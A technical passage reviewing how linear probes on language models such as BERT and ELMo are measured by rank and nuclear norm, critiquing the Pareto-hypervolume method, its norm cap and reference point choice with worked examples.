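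The threshold depends on each task's own best accuracy, so a low rank can also mean that the probe fails at every rank. On the last layer of BERT, the control for relation types needs only 24 directions, but its accuracy is 0.20. When Hernandez and Andreas gave BERT random weights, the same control needed only one direction, with an accuracy of 0.10 or 0.11. Parts of speech need four directions in BERT's context-free word vectors and seven in layer 8, but the word vectors do not necessarily store them more compactly, because the probe only has to reach an accuracy of 0.81 on the word vectors, compared with 0.88 on layer 8.

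A tolerance of 0.05 is also loose when the best accuracy is high. A linear probe on all of ELMo1 tags 97% of words correctly, so the five-direction probe, at 93%, makes more than twice as many errors. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 97.0% with ten directions. The count for ELMo1 is therefore five or about ten, depending on the tolerance.

The rank of 256 for random labels needs even more care to interpret. A linear probe with 45 classes can use at most 44 directions, so such a high rank can only arise with a nonlinear classifier. Hernandez and Andreas chose a nonlinear classifier to separate where the information lies from how capable the probe is. However, its hidden layer has as many units as inputs, so the classifier grows with the rank. At rank 5 it has five hidden units, and a linear classifier on the same five directions does slightly better, at 0.94.

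The classifier's first matrix can absorb the matrix that reduces the representation, so for tagging, the whole probe at rank r is equivalent to an ordinary hidden-layer probe with r hidden units. Hewitt and Liang had already trained that probe on ELMo1. With ten units, if their caption is right, it gave 80.6% of words the correct random label. Most of the memorisation therefore takes about ten directions, and the remaining 246 add the last few points of accuracy needed to pass the threshold, so comparing 5 with 256 greatly exaggerates the difference between real and random labels.

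### Why dependency edges break the pattern

On dependency edges, the order reverses in most of BERT's layers, and the control task needs fewer directions than the real one. In layer 1, the real task takes 17 directions to reach 0.71, while the control takes nine to reach 0.80. Low rank is therefore not reliable evidence of structure, since by that measure BERT's first layer would be organised around the control task's arbitrary rule.

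Hernandez and Andreas suspect that the control is too easy. It has only three possible answers, so a nonlinear classifier could memorise each word's answer from few directions. As support, they note that linear probes are less accurate on this control. But the difference is small, since a linear probe on the same nine directions still reaches an accuracy of 0.76. On the real task, switching to a linear probe lowers accuracy more, from 0.71 to 0.63. The small number of answers therefore seems to explain most of the exception. With three answers instead of 45, the probe has to store much less about each word, and many words can share a region of the subspace by chance.

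The nonlinear classifier matters more when there are many labels. With random part-of-speech tags on ELMo's context-free word vectors, it scores 0.95 from 256 directions, and a linear probe scores 0.77. In principle, a strong enough classifier makes rank meaningless. If each word type has a single fixed vector, nearly any direction gives each type a different value. A large enough network can map those values to any labels, so the rank would be 1 for every task.

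A low rank is evidence of structure only when the task has many labels and the part of the probe after the projection is weak. Even then, researchers must compare it with the rank for a control task that has the same number of labels, and report the accuracy on both tasks alongside the ranks.

### Whether the network uses the directions

A low-rank probe can still depend on many neurons, because each direction is a weighted combination of coordinates. Hernandez and Andreas trained probes with ten directions on BERT and then zeroed the representation's coordinates one by one, always choosing the one whose removal did the least damage. Part-of-speech accuracy stayed roughly steady until about 512 of the 768 coordinates remained. A smaller set might be enough, because the search never restores a coordinate after removing it.

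They also tested whether BERT itself uses the directions. They found three that distinguish verb forms and four that distinguish kinds of nouns, and projected them out of BERT's last layer at a masked word. The test used sentences like "The author that the senators hurt is okay", where the verb must agree with "author" despite the plural noun in between. Removing the verb directions weakened BERT's preference for the correct verb form but hardly changed its choice of nouns. The total probability of verbs in the verb's position fell only from 0.54 to 0.50, so BERT could still predict that a verb belonged there. The test used only three groups of 13 sentences, with four variants of each, but it links the subspace to the model's behaviour, which probe accuracy cannot do.

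The smallest sufficient subspace may be only part of what the network stores about a feature. Hernandez and Andreas repeated the test with an existing method that removes directions until no linear classifier can predict the label. This lowered the probability of a verb to 0.38, so BERT evidently has directions outside the smallest subspace that also help to identify verbs.

### Learning the rank during training

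Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, avoid training a separate probe for every rank. They start from the singular value decomposition of the structural probe's matrix, B = UDVᵀ. Since U only rotates or reflects the result, it has no effect on distances, and they drop it. This leaves a rotation V and one scaling weight s for each direction v:

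predicted distance = s₁²(v₁·(hᵢ − hⱼ))² + s₂²(v₂·(hᵢ − hⱼ))² + …

A penalty keeps V close to an exact rotation, and most of the scaling weights then shrink to nearly zero during training. Limisiewicz and Mareček discard every direction whose weight is below 0.0001 and count the rest. Removing those directions barely changes the correlations, and the count is about the same for any small threshold.

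They applied the method to BERT-large, whose hidden vectors have 1,024 coordinates. Some probes predict the distance between two words, and others predict each word's depth from the squared length of its transformed vector. The lexical targets come from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. The control probes fit randomly generated trees. The table gives rank correlations between predictions and targets, with and without a penalty on the sum of the scaling weights' absolute values. Because V is a rotation, that sum is the nuclear norm of B.

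| Target | Directions | Correlation | Directions, with penalty | Correlation, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency depth | 137 | 0.858 | 26 | 0.856 |
| Dependency distance | 189 | 0.842 | 76 | 0.835 |
| Lexical depth | 19 | 0.884 | 19 | 0.875 |
| Lexical distance | 263 | 0.805 | 92 | 0.792 |
| Position in sentence | 20 | 0.983 | 11 | 0.982 |
| Distance in sentence | 98 | 0.979 | 38 | 0.978 |
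| Random depth | 259 | 0.128 | 6 | 0.037 |
| Random distance | 399 | 0.222 | 116 | 0.208 |

Lexical depth and sentence position need 19 and 20 directions. The random trees use 259 and 399, yet their correlations are weak, even though Limisiewicz and Mareček measured them on the training data, where memorising would help. They attribute the high counts to the capacity that memorisation requires. That may explain the count for random distances, but lexical distance is clearly not random and still uses more directions than random depth. With the penalty, random depth falls to six directions because the probe has learned almost nothing, as with the controls on untrained BERT.

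Probes trained without the penalty also use many more directions than they need. For dependency distance, the penalty reduces the number of directions from 189 to 76, which is within the range of Hewitt and Manning's sweep, and lowers the correlation by 0.007. For dependency depth, a stronger penalty leaves a single direction, and the correlation is still 0.822.

On random trees, the original structural probe reached correlations of 0.206 for depth and 0.242 for distance, while the orthogonal probe reached 0.136 and 0.220. Limisiewicz and Mareček conclude that their orthogonal probe is less prone to memorise, and they say it has fewer degrees of freedom. But the original probe's predictions depend only on the symmetric matrix BᵀB, which has 1,024 × 1,025 / 2 = 524,800 free entries. The orthogonal probe has the same number of free parameters, 523,776 for the rotation and 1,024 for the scaling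 weights. The two probes can express the same predictions, as the paper shows, so the lower correlations must come from how they train.

When the probes for all targets shared one rotation, their selected directions were comparable. In layer 16, the probe for dependency distance used 126 directions and the probe for lexical distance used 131, with none in common. The probe for distance in the sentence used 70, including 23 that the dependency distance probe also used. That overlap fits Diego-Simón and colleagues' finding that structural probes rely on word order.

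### Counting directions in large language models

The choice of directions affects how many are needed at least as much in newer models. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) fits linear maps of increasing rank from a language model's representations to the brain activity of people listening to speech. Prediction stops improving at tens of directions, with a mean of 20 in one dataset. Principal component analysis, which picks the directions in which the representations vary most, generally needs hundreds to predict as well. Directions that matter for a target can have little variance, so counting principal components can greatly overstate the rank.

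A common check for memorisation is to repeat a probe on only the top principal components. *AdaptiveK* (2025) does this when probing for the complexity of a text, using the top 10 to 500 components, because a probe on 2,048 coordinates could memorise a lot. Success with ten components is evidence against memorisation, but a probe may fail only because the discarded components included a low-variance direction that carried the feature.

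Many probes on language models separate two classes, such as harmful and harmless, and these have rank 1 whatever they have learned. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) stacks the weight vectors of probes for many kinds of harm and takes the effective rank of the stack, which is the number of largest singular values needed for their squares to reach 95% of the total. The effective rank is 1 in all but one layer, but squaring gives more weight to the largest value. Singular values of 10 and 2 would also give an effective rank of 1, because 100 is 96% of 104. A second set of probes, trained on representations orthogonalised against the first set, also nearly shared one direction, so an effective rank of 1 does not mean that harmfulness occupies only one direction in the model.

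Removing directions tests for such leftovers more directly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removes subspaces of 1 to 100 directions that carry the language of a text, then tests two probes on what remains. One keeps the weights it learned on the original activations, and the other is retrained after the removal. If only the first fails, the language is still linearly readable from other directions.

*Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) uses the model itself as the classifier instead of training a separate one. At a chosen layer, it replaces each activation h with μ + UUᵀ(h − μ), where μ is an average activation and the k columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors. This keeps only the variation within k directions, and the model's remaining layers then run as usual. Training chooses U to keep the model's output close to the original, so there are no external labels for a probe to memorise. The paper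 repeats the search at different ranks and measures how much held-out task performance remains. However, training selects the k directions from the full width of the representation, so a wider model offers more ways to find a subspace that works.

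## Penalising a probe's nuclear norm

Another way to simplify a probe is to add the nuclear norm to its training loss, as Pimentel and colleagues did in *Pareto Probing*. For n labelled words, where hᵢ is the representation of word i and tᵢ is its correct label, the probe minimises

loss = −[log p(t₁ | h₁) + … + log p(tₙ | hₙ)] + λ × (nuclear norm of W)

The first part is the cross-entropy, which is low when the probe gives the correct labels high probability. The second part, the penalty, is λ times the nuclear norm of W. With λ = 0, this is ordinary probe training. As λ rises, training keeps a direction of W only if it lowers the cross-entropy by more than it increases the penalty.

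Both parts are convex, so every local minimum of the sum is a global one. For any positive λ, the exact solution has the lowest cross-entropy of any probe whose norm is no larger, since any such probe with lower cross-entropy would also have a lower total loss. Training with many values of λ therefore shows how well a linear probe can fit the training data at each norm. Pimentel and colleagues plot each probe's accuracy against its norm and keep the Pareto frontier, which consists of the probes that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity. The area under the frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, gives each representation a single score.

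### The experiments

Pimentel and colleagues compared six kinds of representation, using sentences in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish from Universal Dependencies, a collection of treebanks that share one annotation scheme. The probes had two tasks. In part-of-speech labelling, the probe predicts a word's tag from its representation. In dependency-arc labelling, it predicts the grammatical relation between two linked words, such as subject or object, from their representations.

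| Representation | Vector for each word | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (multilingual) | Depends on the sentence | All five |
| ALBERT | Depends on the sentence | English |
| RoBERTa | Depends on the sentence | English |
| fastText | One pretrained vector per word type | All five |
| One-hot | One vector per word type, random at first and then trained with the probe | All five |
| Random | One random vector per word type, never trained | All five |

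BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa are transformer language models that split some words into pieces, so Pimentel and colleagues averaged the output vectors of each word's pieces. A true one-hot vector has one coordinate for every word type, with a 1 for the word it represents and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by a matrix picks out one column, so training a separate vector for each word type is equivalent to putting a trained linear layer between the one-hot vector and the probe. Word types that never occur in the training data get a new random vector.

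They trained 4,400 linear probes. For each combination of language, representation and task, 50 had the penalty and 50 had a limit on rank, imposed by factoring W. They spread λ evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2⁻¹⁰ (about 0.001) to 8, and also included λ = 0. The most heavily penalised probes did best on one-hot vectors, ahead of BERT, and the rank-limited probes showed a similar trend.

Pimentel and colleagues expected any penalty to lower test accuracy. They argued that a linear probe has few features and a large training set, so it underfits and a penalty would not help. This is plausible for English but doubtful for Marathi, because its treebank has fewer than 4,000 words and a probe on BERT's 768 coordinates has more weights than that. The argument also fails for Hewitt and Liang's dependency probe, which dropout made more accurate.

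### What the penalty does to the singular values

Soft-thresholding, which Chen and colleagues describe for approximating a matrix, can also serve as a training step. Tuzhilina and Hastie (2021), in *Weighted Low-Rank Matrix Approximation*, use it to fill in matrices with missing entries. Each round takes a gradient step on the loss without the penalty, then subtracts the step size times λ from every singular value of the updated matrix, setting any negative results to zero. This procedure, called proximal gradient descent, also works for a probe's cross-entropy, which is likewise convex and smooth.

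Suppose W has singular values 5, 2 and 0.5 after the gradient step, and the amount to subtract is 1. The table compares soft-thresholding with two alternatives.

| Operation | Singular values afterwards | Rank | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 2, 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Soft-thresholding by 1 | 4, 1, 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Keeping the two largest | 5, 2, 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Plain gradient step on the norm | 4, 1, 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 |

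Soft-thresholding replaces each singular value s with the x ≥ 0 that minimises ½(x − s)² + x. For s = 5, x is 4. For s = 0.5, x is exactly 0, because raising it above zero always increases the second term by more than it reduces the first. With a rank limit of two, the corresponding step keeps the two largest singular values and sets the rest to zero. Tuzhilina and Hastie say the soft-thresholding method is guaranteed to approach the minimum, with an error that shrinks at least in proportion to one over the number of rounds. The rank-limited method has no such guarantee, because the matrices of limited rank do not form a convex set.

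The last row of the table shows what happens when the norm is just another term in the loss. The gradient of the nuclear norm lowers every non-zero singular value at the same rate, however small it is. A step of 1 takes 0.5 past zero to −0.5, but singular values cannot be negative, so the singular value is still 0.5 and its direction is reversed. The next step reverses it again. Smaller steps reduce the overshoot, but the value still doesn't settle at zero, and noise from training on small batches of data has the same effect. The norm ends up nearly right, while the computed rank stays at its maximum.

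Probe-Ably, a tool for running probing experiments, implements this penalty in *Source code for probe_ably.core.models.linear*, which its developers adapted from the repository for *Pareto Probing*. The code adds λ times the nuclear norm to the cross-entropy and contains no thresholding step. A disabled function computes the rank by counting the singular values above 0.001, so the result would depend on that cutoff. The code also appends the bias vector b to W as an extra column before it takes the norm. A probe that ignores its input and always predicts the most common tag therefore still has a positive norm, because it needs a bias.

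The same range of λ could penalise a probe very weakly or very strongly, depending on how the loss is scaled. The paper's equation sums the cross-entropy over all n words, whereas Probe-Ably averages it over each batch and converts it to bits. For a training set of 100,000 words, λ = 8 with the summed loss has the same effect as λ = 0.00008 with the averaged loss, before the conversion to bits.

When the loss is averaged over examples, the strongest penalties set all the probe's weights to zero. Probe-Ably rescales every representation to length 1, so the input has length √2 once it includes a 1 for the bias. When all the weights are zero, the difference between the predicted and true probabilities is a vector of length less than 1. Moving the weights away from zero therefore reduces the loss by at most √2/ln 2, or about 2.04, bits per unit of nuclear norm. Because the loss is convex, this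 limit also holds for larger weights. Any λ above 2.04 therefore keeps the weights at zero, and the probe gives every label the same probability. If Pimentel and colleagues used the same scaling, seven or eight of their 50 values of λ were above 2.04.

When λ is just below the value at which the weights first become non-zero, the best probe usually has rank 1. *Complexity of Linear Minimization and Projection on Some Sets* (2021) describes the matrices with nuclear norm at most 1 as exactly the weighted averages of rank-1 matrices uvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors. For a small step from zero with a fixed nuclear norm, the loss therefore falls fastest along a single such matrix, given by the singular vectors for the gradient's largest singular value. More directions enter as λ falls, so an exact sweep over λ would also be a sweep over rank, though the rank need not rise at every step.

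### A rank limit and a norm penalty restrict different things

Pimentel and colleagues distinguish a probe's capacity, which is the set of functions it can represent, from its bias, which is how likely training is to find each of those functions. A rank limit reduces capacity. For instance, a rank-1 probe computes a single number from the representation, so it must give the same label to any two words with the same number, however much training data shows that their labels differ. A norm penalty changes the bias, because it leaves every matrix W available but adds more to the training loss for those with a larger norm.

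They also distinguish between measuring a family of probes and measuring one trained probe. A rank limit of 10 describes the whole family of probes that satisfy it, before any are trained, while a nuclear norm of 150 describes one probe after training. They say selectivity estimates the capacity of a family under particular training settings. Differences between these measures are hard to interpret because they depend on the structure of the text and the training procedure as well as on capacity.

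The contrast between capacity and bias is less sharp than it looks, because a penalised probe also has the lowest cross-entropy of any probe whose nuclear norm is no larger than its own. Imposing that norm as a hard limit would therefore give the same cross-entropy. With a penalty, however, the limit depends on the data. For the same λ, labels that are easy to predict from the representation can lead to a larger norm than labels that are not, so two probes trained with equal λ need not be equally complex.

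Even a hard limit on the norm does not restrict which labels a linear probe can choose. Dividing W and b by 100 leaves the probe's accuracy unchanged but makes the probe a hundred times simpler as measured by its norm. If the comparison included every possible linear probe, the best accuracy would be available at any norm above zero, and the frontier would be flat. The frontier that Pimentel and colleagues plot slopes because it includes only probes trained to minimise cross-entropy, which is lower when a probe is more confident in correct answers. A low norm forces such a probe to be less confident, but its accuracy falls only because it also has to give up weak directions or divide its limited weight differently among directions.

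Rank has no such problem, since rescaling does not change it, but it is a coarse measure. A nonzero K-class probe can only have a rank from 1 to K. Universal Dependencies has 17 part-of-speech tags, so 50 rank-limited probes for this task have at most 17 different ranks. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021), the paper that introduced Probe-Ably, gives this limited range of values as the reason for using the nuclear norm. It recommends rank only as an option when there are many labels.

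The norm varies continuously, so each of the 50 values of λ can give a different point on the plot. This advantage over rank is greatest with two classes, where every working probe has rank 1 after centring. But some of the extra detail reflects only how confident the probe is.

### The link to description length

Pimentel and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to treat the norm as complexity. They connect it to the description length that Voita and Titov measure, which counts the bits for the probe as well as for the labels. An outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send. If the receiver has a prior distribution over weight matrices, the total message length is the cross-entropy of the labels, in bits, plus −log₂ of the prior for W. A penalty on W would then be the length of the part that describes the probe.

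The prior that they propose is proportional to

exp(−(λ/2) × (nuclear norm of W)²)

They equate this with a matrix normal distribution, which here means that every entry of W is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. But the Gaussian's exponent contains the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squared singular values, whereas the proposed prior squares their sum:

(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)² = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + 2σ₁σ₂ + …

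Unlike the squared nuclear norm, the Gaussian's exponent contains no products of different singular values. For the 2-by-2 identity matrix, whose singular values are both 1, the squared Frobenius norm is 2 and the squared nuclear norm is 4. Pimentel and colleagues made the claim in the original conference paper and kept it in the revised version. The paper's ACL Anthology record lists both versions but no correction.

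The missing products make the nuclear norm favour low rank. A matrix with the single singular value 10 has the same squared Frobenius norm as one with singular values 8 and 6, so both are equally simple under the Gaussian prior, but the second has nearly twice the squared nuclear norm. The experiments penalise the nuclear norm itself, so the mistake does not affect their results, but it does remove the Gaussian justification for interpreting that norm as a description length.

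The proposed prior would not match the loss even without this mistake, because the loss contains the norm and the prior contains its square. The prior that does match is proportional to exp(−λ × nuclear norm). It is a legitimate distribution, but its density has to integrate to 1 over all K × d entries of W, and the constant that ensures this depends on λ. Substituting W/λ for W shows that the negative logarithm of the density is

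λ × (nuclear norm of W) − Kd log λ + a constant that depends on K and d

For a probe with 17 classes on a representation of width 768, Kd is 13,056, so doubling λ lowers the middle term by 13,056 bits and raises the first. When λ differs from probe to probe, as it does in these experiments, the penalties in their training losses are not comparable as message lengths. One could score all the probes with a single agreed λ, whatever value each had in training. The nuclear norm would then rank them by the message length of their weights, if they had the same number of classes and the same width.

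Averaging the cross-entropy also makes the implied prior stricter as the training set grows. The description length covers all n labels, so it needs the total cross-entropy. Multiplying the averaged loss by n to get this total also multiplies the penalty by n. The same λ would then imply a much stricter prior for English than for Marathi, only because English has more training data.

Voita and Titov estimate the description length with two kinds of code rather than a norm. The variational code measures the size of the probe, and the online code measures how much data the probe needs to predict the labels well. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the online code depends only on the probe's output probabilities, not its weights, so it can be used to compare probes of entirely different types.

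Pimentel and colleagues warn that any complexity measure based on a prior over weights depends on the choice of prior, which one can always "hack", in their word, to favour particular probes. Suppose one probe has the single singular value 10 and another has singular values 6 and 6. The first is simpler by nuclear norm (10 against 12), but the second is simpler under a Gaussian prior, which penalises the sum of squares (100 against 72). Both priors are reasonable, and we cannot tell from the training data which one measures complexity correctly. For this reason, they also measured complexity by how well a probe can memorise shuffled labels, which requires no prior over its weights.

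## Normalising the measures and capping the norm

Pimentel and colleagues measure the Pareto hypervolume, which is the area under a representation's curve of accuracy against complexity. This area depends on where the complexity axis ends. For rank, the axis ends at the largest possible rank, but the nuclear norm has no largest value, so they had to choose an end point.

### From a curve to a score

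Suppose a researcher trains four probes on one representation, with these results:

| Probe | Nuclear norm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.90 |

Probe 3 is not on the Pareto frontier, because probe 2 is both simpler and more accurate. The other three probes form a staircase. The best available accuracy is 0 below a norm of 10, then 0.60 up to 20, 0.80 up to 60, and 0.90 from there on. If the axis ends at 100, the area under the staircase is

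0.60 × 10 + 0.80 × 40 + 0.90 × 40 = 74

Dividing by the length of the axis gives a score of 0.74. This is the average accuracy of the best probe within a norm budget drawn at random between 0 and 100. Choosing the cap therefore means deciding which budgets to include in the average.

An extra probe can raise the area but never lower it, so a fair comparison needs the same number of probes for each representation. Even then, the same values of λ can produce differently spaced norms on two representations. If two neighbouring norms are far apart, the staircase stays flat between them, and the representation loses area that a probe trained with another value of λ might have added.

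Without a cap, the area is infinite, because the staircase above adds 0.90 for every further unit of norm. Pimentel and colleagues note that the hypervolume is undefined in this case and that complexity must be restricted to a bounded interval. Dividing by the length of the axis does not remove the need for a cap. For any cap C above 60, the score in the example is 0.90 − 16/C, which approaches 0.90, the accuracy of the best probe, as C grows. If the cap is very large, simplicity therefore has little effect on the score.

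### Why the nuclear norm has no maximum

The weights of some unpenalised probes would keep growing for as long as training continued. Suppose a two-class probe classifies every training word correctly, and gives one of them a probability of 0.88 for the correct class. Doubling the weights and the bias raises this probability to 0.98 and lowers the word's cross-entropy from 0.127 to 0.018. It also lowers the cross-entropy of every other word. Scaling them up further always lowers the training loss again, so the loss has no minimum at any finite W.

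Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast the weights grow. They consider separable data, meaning that some linear classifier gets every training example right. For almost all such datasets, gradient descent with small enough steps produces, after t steps,

W(t) = Ŵ log t + R(t)

where R(t) stays bounded. Ŵ is the matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm for which the correct class outscores every other class by at least 1 on every training example.

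The nuclear norm grows logarithmically because the gradient shrinks as the probe becomes more confident. Once the correct class's score leads by m, the gradient is roughly proportional to e^(−m), so each further unit of lead takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. As a result, each tenfold increase in training time eventually adds about 2.3 times the nuclear norm of Ŵ to the probe's nuclear norm. When the classes are only just separable, Ŵ has to be large, so the norm grows faster.

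Soudry and colleagues saw similar growth in an image classifier, although they trained the whole network rather than a probe on fixed activations. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the Frobenius norm of the last layer's weights doubled from 13.6 to 27.5. Validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the network became more confident in its remaining mistakes. Stopping training when validation loss stops improving will therefore give a smaller norm than waiting for validation error to stop improving.

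The formula applies to plain gradient descent. With Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the weights can settle in a different direction, but there are still no finite weights that minimise the loss.

The norm of W can grow without bound even if a linear boundary separates only one label from the rest. Punctuation could be such a label. Training can keep adding multiples of that boundary's weights and offset to the label's row of W and its bias. This raises the label's score on its own words and lowers it on all others, so the loss falls on every word. Separation is easier in a wide representation because the probe has more coordinates to combine.

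Any positive penalty weight λ keeps the norm of the optimal probe finite. A probe with all weights at zero gives the K labels equal probability, so its average loss is log₂ K bits. The optimal probe's total loss, including the penalty, cannot be higher than this, so its norm is at most (log₂ K)/λ if the cross-entropy is averaged and in bits. For 17 labels and the smallest positive λ that Pimentel and colleagues used, the limit is about 4,200. Because this limit depends on λ, it is not a natural maximum for the norm, and probes trained with λ = 0 may be limited only by the length of training.

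### The caps of 400 and 700

Pimentel and colleagues capped the norm at 400 for part-of-speech and dependency-arc labelling, and at 700 for dependency parsing, where the probe has to find which word each word depends on. They explain that the norm needs a cap because it is unbounded, but give no reason for either number. The cap of 700 affects only their plots, because they report no norm-based hypervolumes for parsing.

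It is not clear whether probes above the cap were discarded or had their norms set to the cap. The area is the same either way, since a probe at the end of the axis has no width to its right. Any accuracy that a probe gains by exceeding a norm of 400 therefore adds nothing to the area.

The cap removes much more of some curves than of others. In the uncapped plots, the norm axis for part-of-speech labelling extends to about 2,000 in English but only about 400 in Marathi. For arc labelling in English, it reaches at least 5,000. The cap therefore keeps nearly all of the Marathi part-of-speech curve but only about a fifth of the English one.

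They then normalised the scores by dividing each volume by the "maximum complexity", which they illustrate with "the maximum rank or norm". This probably means that they divided every norm-based area by 400, but it could also mean that they divided by the largest norm any probe reached on that representation, which would change the scores. Suppose probes on a representation reach an accuracy of 0.85 at norm 20 and never improve on it. The representation scores 0.81 if the axis runs to 400, but only 0.68 if its largest probe has norm 100 and the axis stops there. Using the largest norm reached would therefore lower a representation's score because none of its probes had a large norm.

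For rank, the divisor is the largest possible rank, the smaller of K and d. Language model representations nearly always have more coordinates than a task has labels, so the maximum is K, and the rank axes in the paper's plots end near the number of labels. A part-of-speech probe with 17 classes has a maximum rank of 17 whether the representation's width is 300 or 4,096, although the probe has 5,100 weights in the first case and 69,632 in the second. Dividing by 17 puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 but does not correct for this difference in width. Neither does a fixed norm cap, because it divides every representation's area by the same number.

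The division also does not make rank scores comparable with norm scores. If the rank axis starts at 0, even a perfect probe of rank 1 scores only 16/17, or 0.94, because no useful probe has a rank below 1. Norm scores have no such loss, because a probe's norm can be arbitrarily close to 0. With 40 labels, the loss in the rank score shrinks to 1/40. This may partly explain why every part-of-speech score in the paper is lower by rank than by norm, while the rank and norm scores for arc labelling, which has more labels, are closer together.

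### How the cap can decide the order

Consider two representations, each with a single step in its curve. A reaches an accuracy of 0.85 at norm 20, B reaches 0.90 at norm 45, and both score zero before that. Their normalised areas at several caps are:

| Cap | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.680 | 0.495 | A |
| 400 | 0.808 | 0.799 | A |
| 470 | 0.814 | 0.814 | Tie |
| 700 | 0.826 | 0.842 | B |
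| 2,200 | 0.842 | 0.882 | B |

Between norms 20 and 45, A builds up a lead over B of 25 × 0.85 = 21.25 in area. Above 45, the lead shrinks by 0.05 per unit of norm, so it reaches zero after another 425 units, at norm 470. The caps of 400 and 700 fall on either side of this point, so switching from one to the other reverses the ranking even though the probes and representations are the same.

The smaller the difference in accuracy, the higher the norm at which B overtakes A. If B reached only 0.86, it would gain on A by 0.01 per unit and not overtake it until a norm of 2,170. When two representations have nearly the same best accuracy, the score therefore mostly reflects which one reaches it at a lower norm.

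Halving a representation's activations has the same effect as halving the cap for that representation alone. If A's activations were half as large, its probes would need weights twice as large to make the same predictions, and A would reach 0.85 at norm 40. Its score at a cap of 400 would fall from 0.808 to 0.765, below B's 0.799, even though its activations carried the same information. Rescaling every representation to a common length, as Probe-Ably does, removes this particular problem.

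### Rankings by norm and by rank

The order of some real representations also changed depending on whether complexity was measured by norm or by rank. The table gives the part-of-speech hypervolumes that Pimentel and colleagues report for multilingual BERT and for fastText, which ignores context.

| Language | BERT, norm | fastText, norm | BERT, rank | fastText, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
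| English | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Finnish | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Marathi | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Turkish | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

In Finnish, fastText leads BERT by 0.04 when complexity is measured by the norm, but trails by 0.02 when it is measured by rank. The order also reverses in Basque, but the differences there are only 0.01 and 0.02, and the paper does not estimate how much the scores would vary if the experiment were repeated. In Turkish, fastText stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 0.04 to 0.01. Switching from norm to rank improves BERT's score relative to fastText's in every language except English. In arc labelling, it does so in all five languages, and a tie at 0.77 in Finnish becomes a lead for BERT of 0.80 to 0.74.

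The cap is probably not the cause of the reversal in Finnish. Pimentel and colleagues say that fastText and one-hot vectors dominate BERT in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, with higher accuracy at any nuclear norm. This can only mean that at least one of the two beats BERT at each norm, because one-hot vectors alone have a smaller norm-based hypervolume than BERT in all three languages. So fastText must beat BERT wherever BERT beats one-hot vectors. If fastText beats BERT at norms of 400 and above, no higher cap could put BERT ahead. The rankings differ because the two measures limit different things. In Finnish, fastText does better than BERT when the norm is limited, but BERT does better on average when the number of directions is limited.

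In English, RoBERTa's ranking depends on the measure. By norm, it scores 0.87, level with fastText and behind BERT at 0.91. By rank, it scores 0.81, ahead of BERT at 0.80 and fastText at 0.77. In arc labelling, RoBERTa scores 0.79 by norm against BERT's 0.87, but the two tie at 0.85 by rank. Only ALBERT keeps its position, with the highest English score on both tasks by either measure.

Pimentel and colleagues used the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which both have 768 coordinates, so a difference in width cannot explain why RoBERTa does so much worse when complexity is measured by norm. RoBERTa's activations may vary less than BERT's along the directions that carry parts of speech. The probe would then need larger weights to read those directions, which would shift its curve to the right, but the number of directions would stay the same. Pimentel and colleagues did not test this, and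 say only that the rank results showed a "similar trend" to the norm results. That is fair for the general shape of the curves but not for the order of the scores.

### Choosing the reference point

The hypervolume comes from multi-objective optimisation, the study of problems with competing goals. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) defines it as the volume of the region that a set of solutions dominates, cut off at a fixed reference point. Choosing that point is a familiar difficulty in the field. For probes, its coordinates are the largest norm and the lowest accuracy that count. Pimentel and colleagues set the norm limit to 400 and, in effect, the accuracy limit to zero.

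Changing the accuracy floor can reverse a ranking as easily as changing the cap. If the cap is 400 and only accuracy above 0.50 counts, representation A has an area of 0.35 × 380 = 133 and B has 0.40 × 355 = 142. B leads here, but A leads when the floor is below 0.14. There is a good case for a floor above zero, because a probe can get some words right by always guessing the most common tag, without using the representation.

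*R2-based Hypervolume Contribution Approximation* (2018) explains that the solutions at the ends of the frontier contribute nothing to the hypervolume when the reference point sits at the worst values found on the frontier, and contribute more as it moves further away. The most accurate probe is at one end, so raising the cap increases its influence on the score. According to *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), hypervolumes can be highly sensitive to the choice of reference point, and any solution outside it adds zero, so a reference point that is too close can leave solutions out of the score.

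When an objective has no worst possible value, *Multi-objective optimization of energy consumption and execution time* (2023), a study of memory design for embedded systems, suggests using the worst value on any of the frontiers being compared. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (2023) follows a common version of this rule, which pools all the frontiers and sets the reference point a tenth of the range beyond the worst value on each objective. This keeps every solution inside the reference point without placing the point too far away.

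For A and B, whose norms are 20 and 45 and whose accuracies are 0.85 and 0.90, the pooled rule gives a largest norm of 47.5 and a lowest accuracy of 0.845. The two areas are then

A: (47.5 − 20) × (0.85 − 0.845) = 0.1375

B: (47.5 − 45) × (0.90 − 0.845) = 0.1375

The tie arises because the rule treats the two advantages as equal whenever one representation contributes a single simpler probe and the other a single more accurate one. Real frontiers have many points, so they need not tie, but the example shows how much of A's lead at a cap of 400 came from the choice of reference point.

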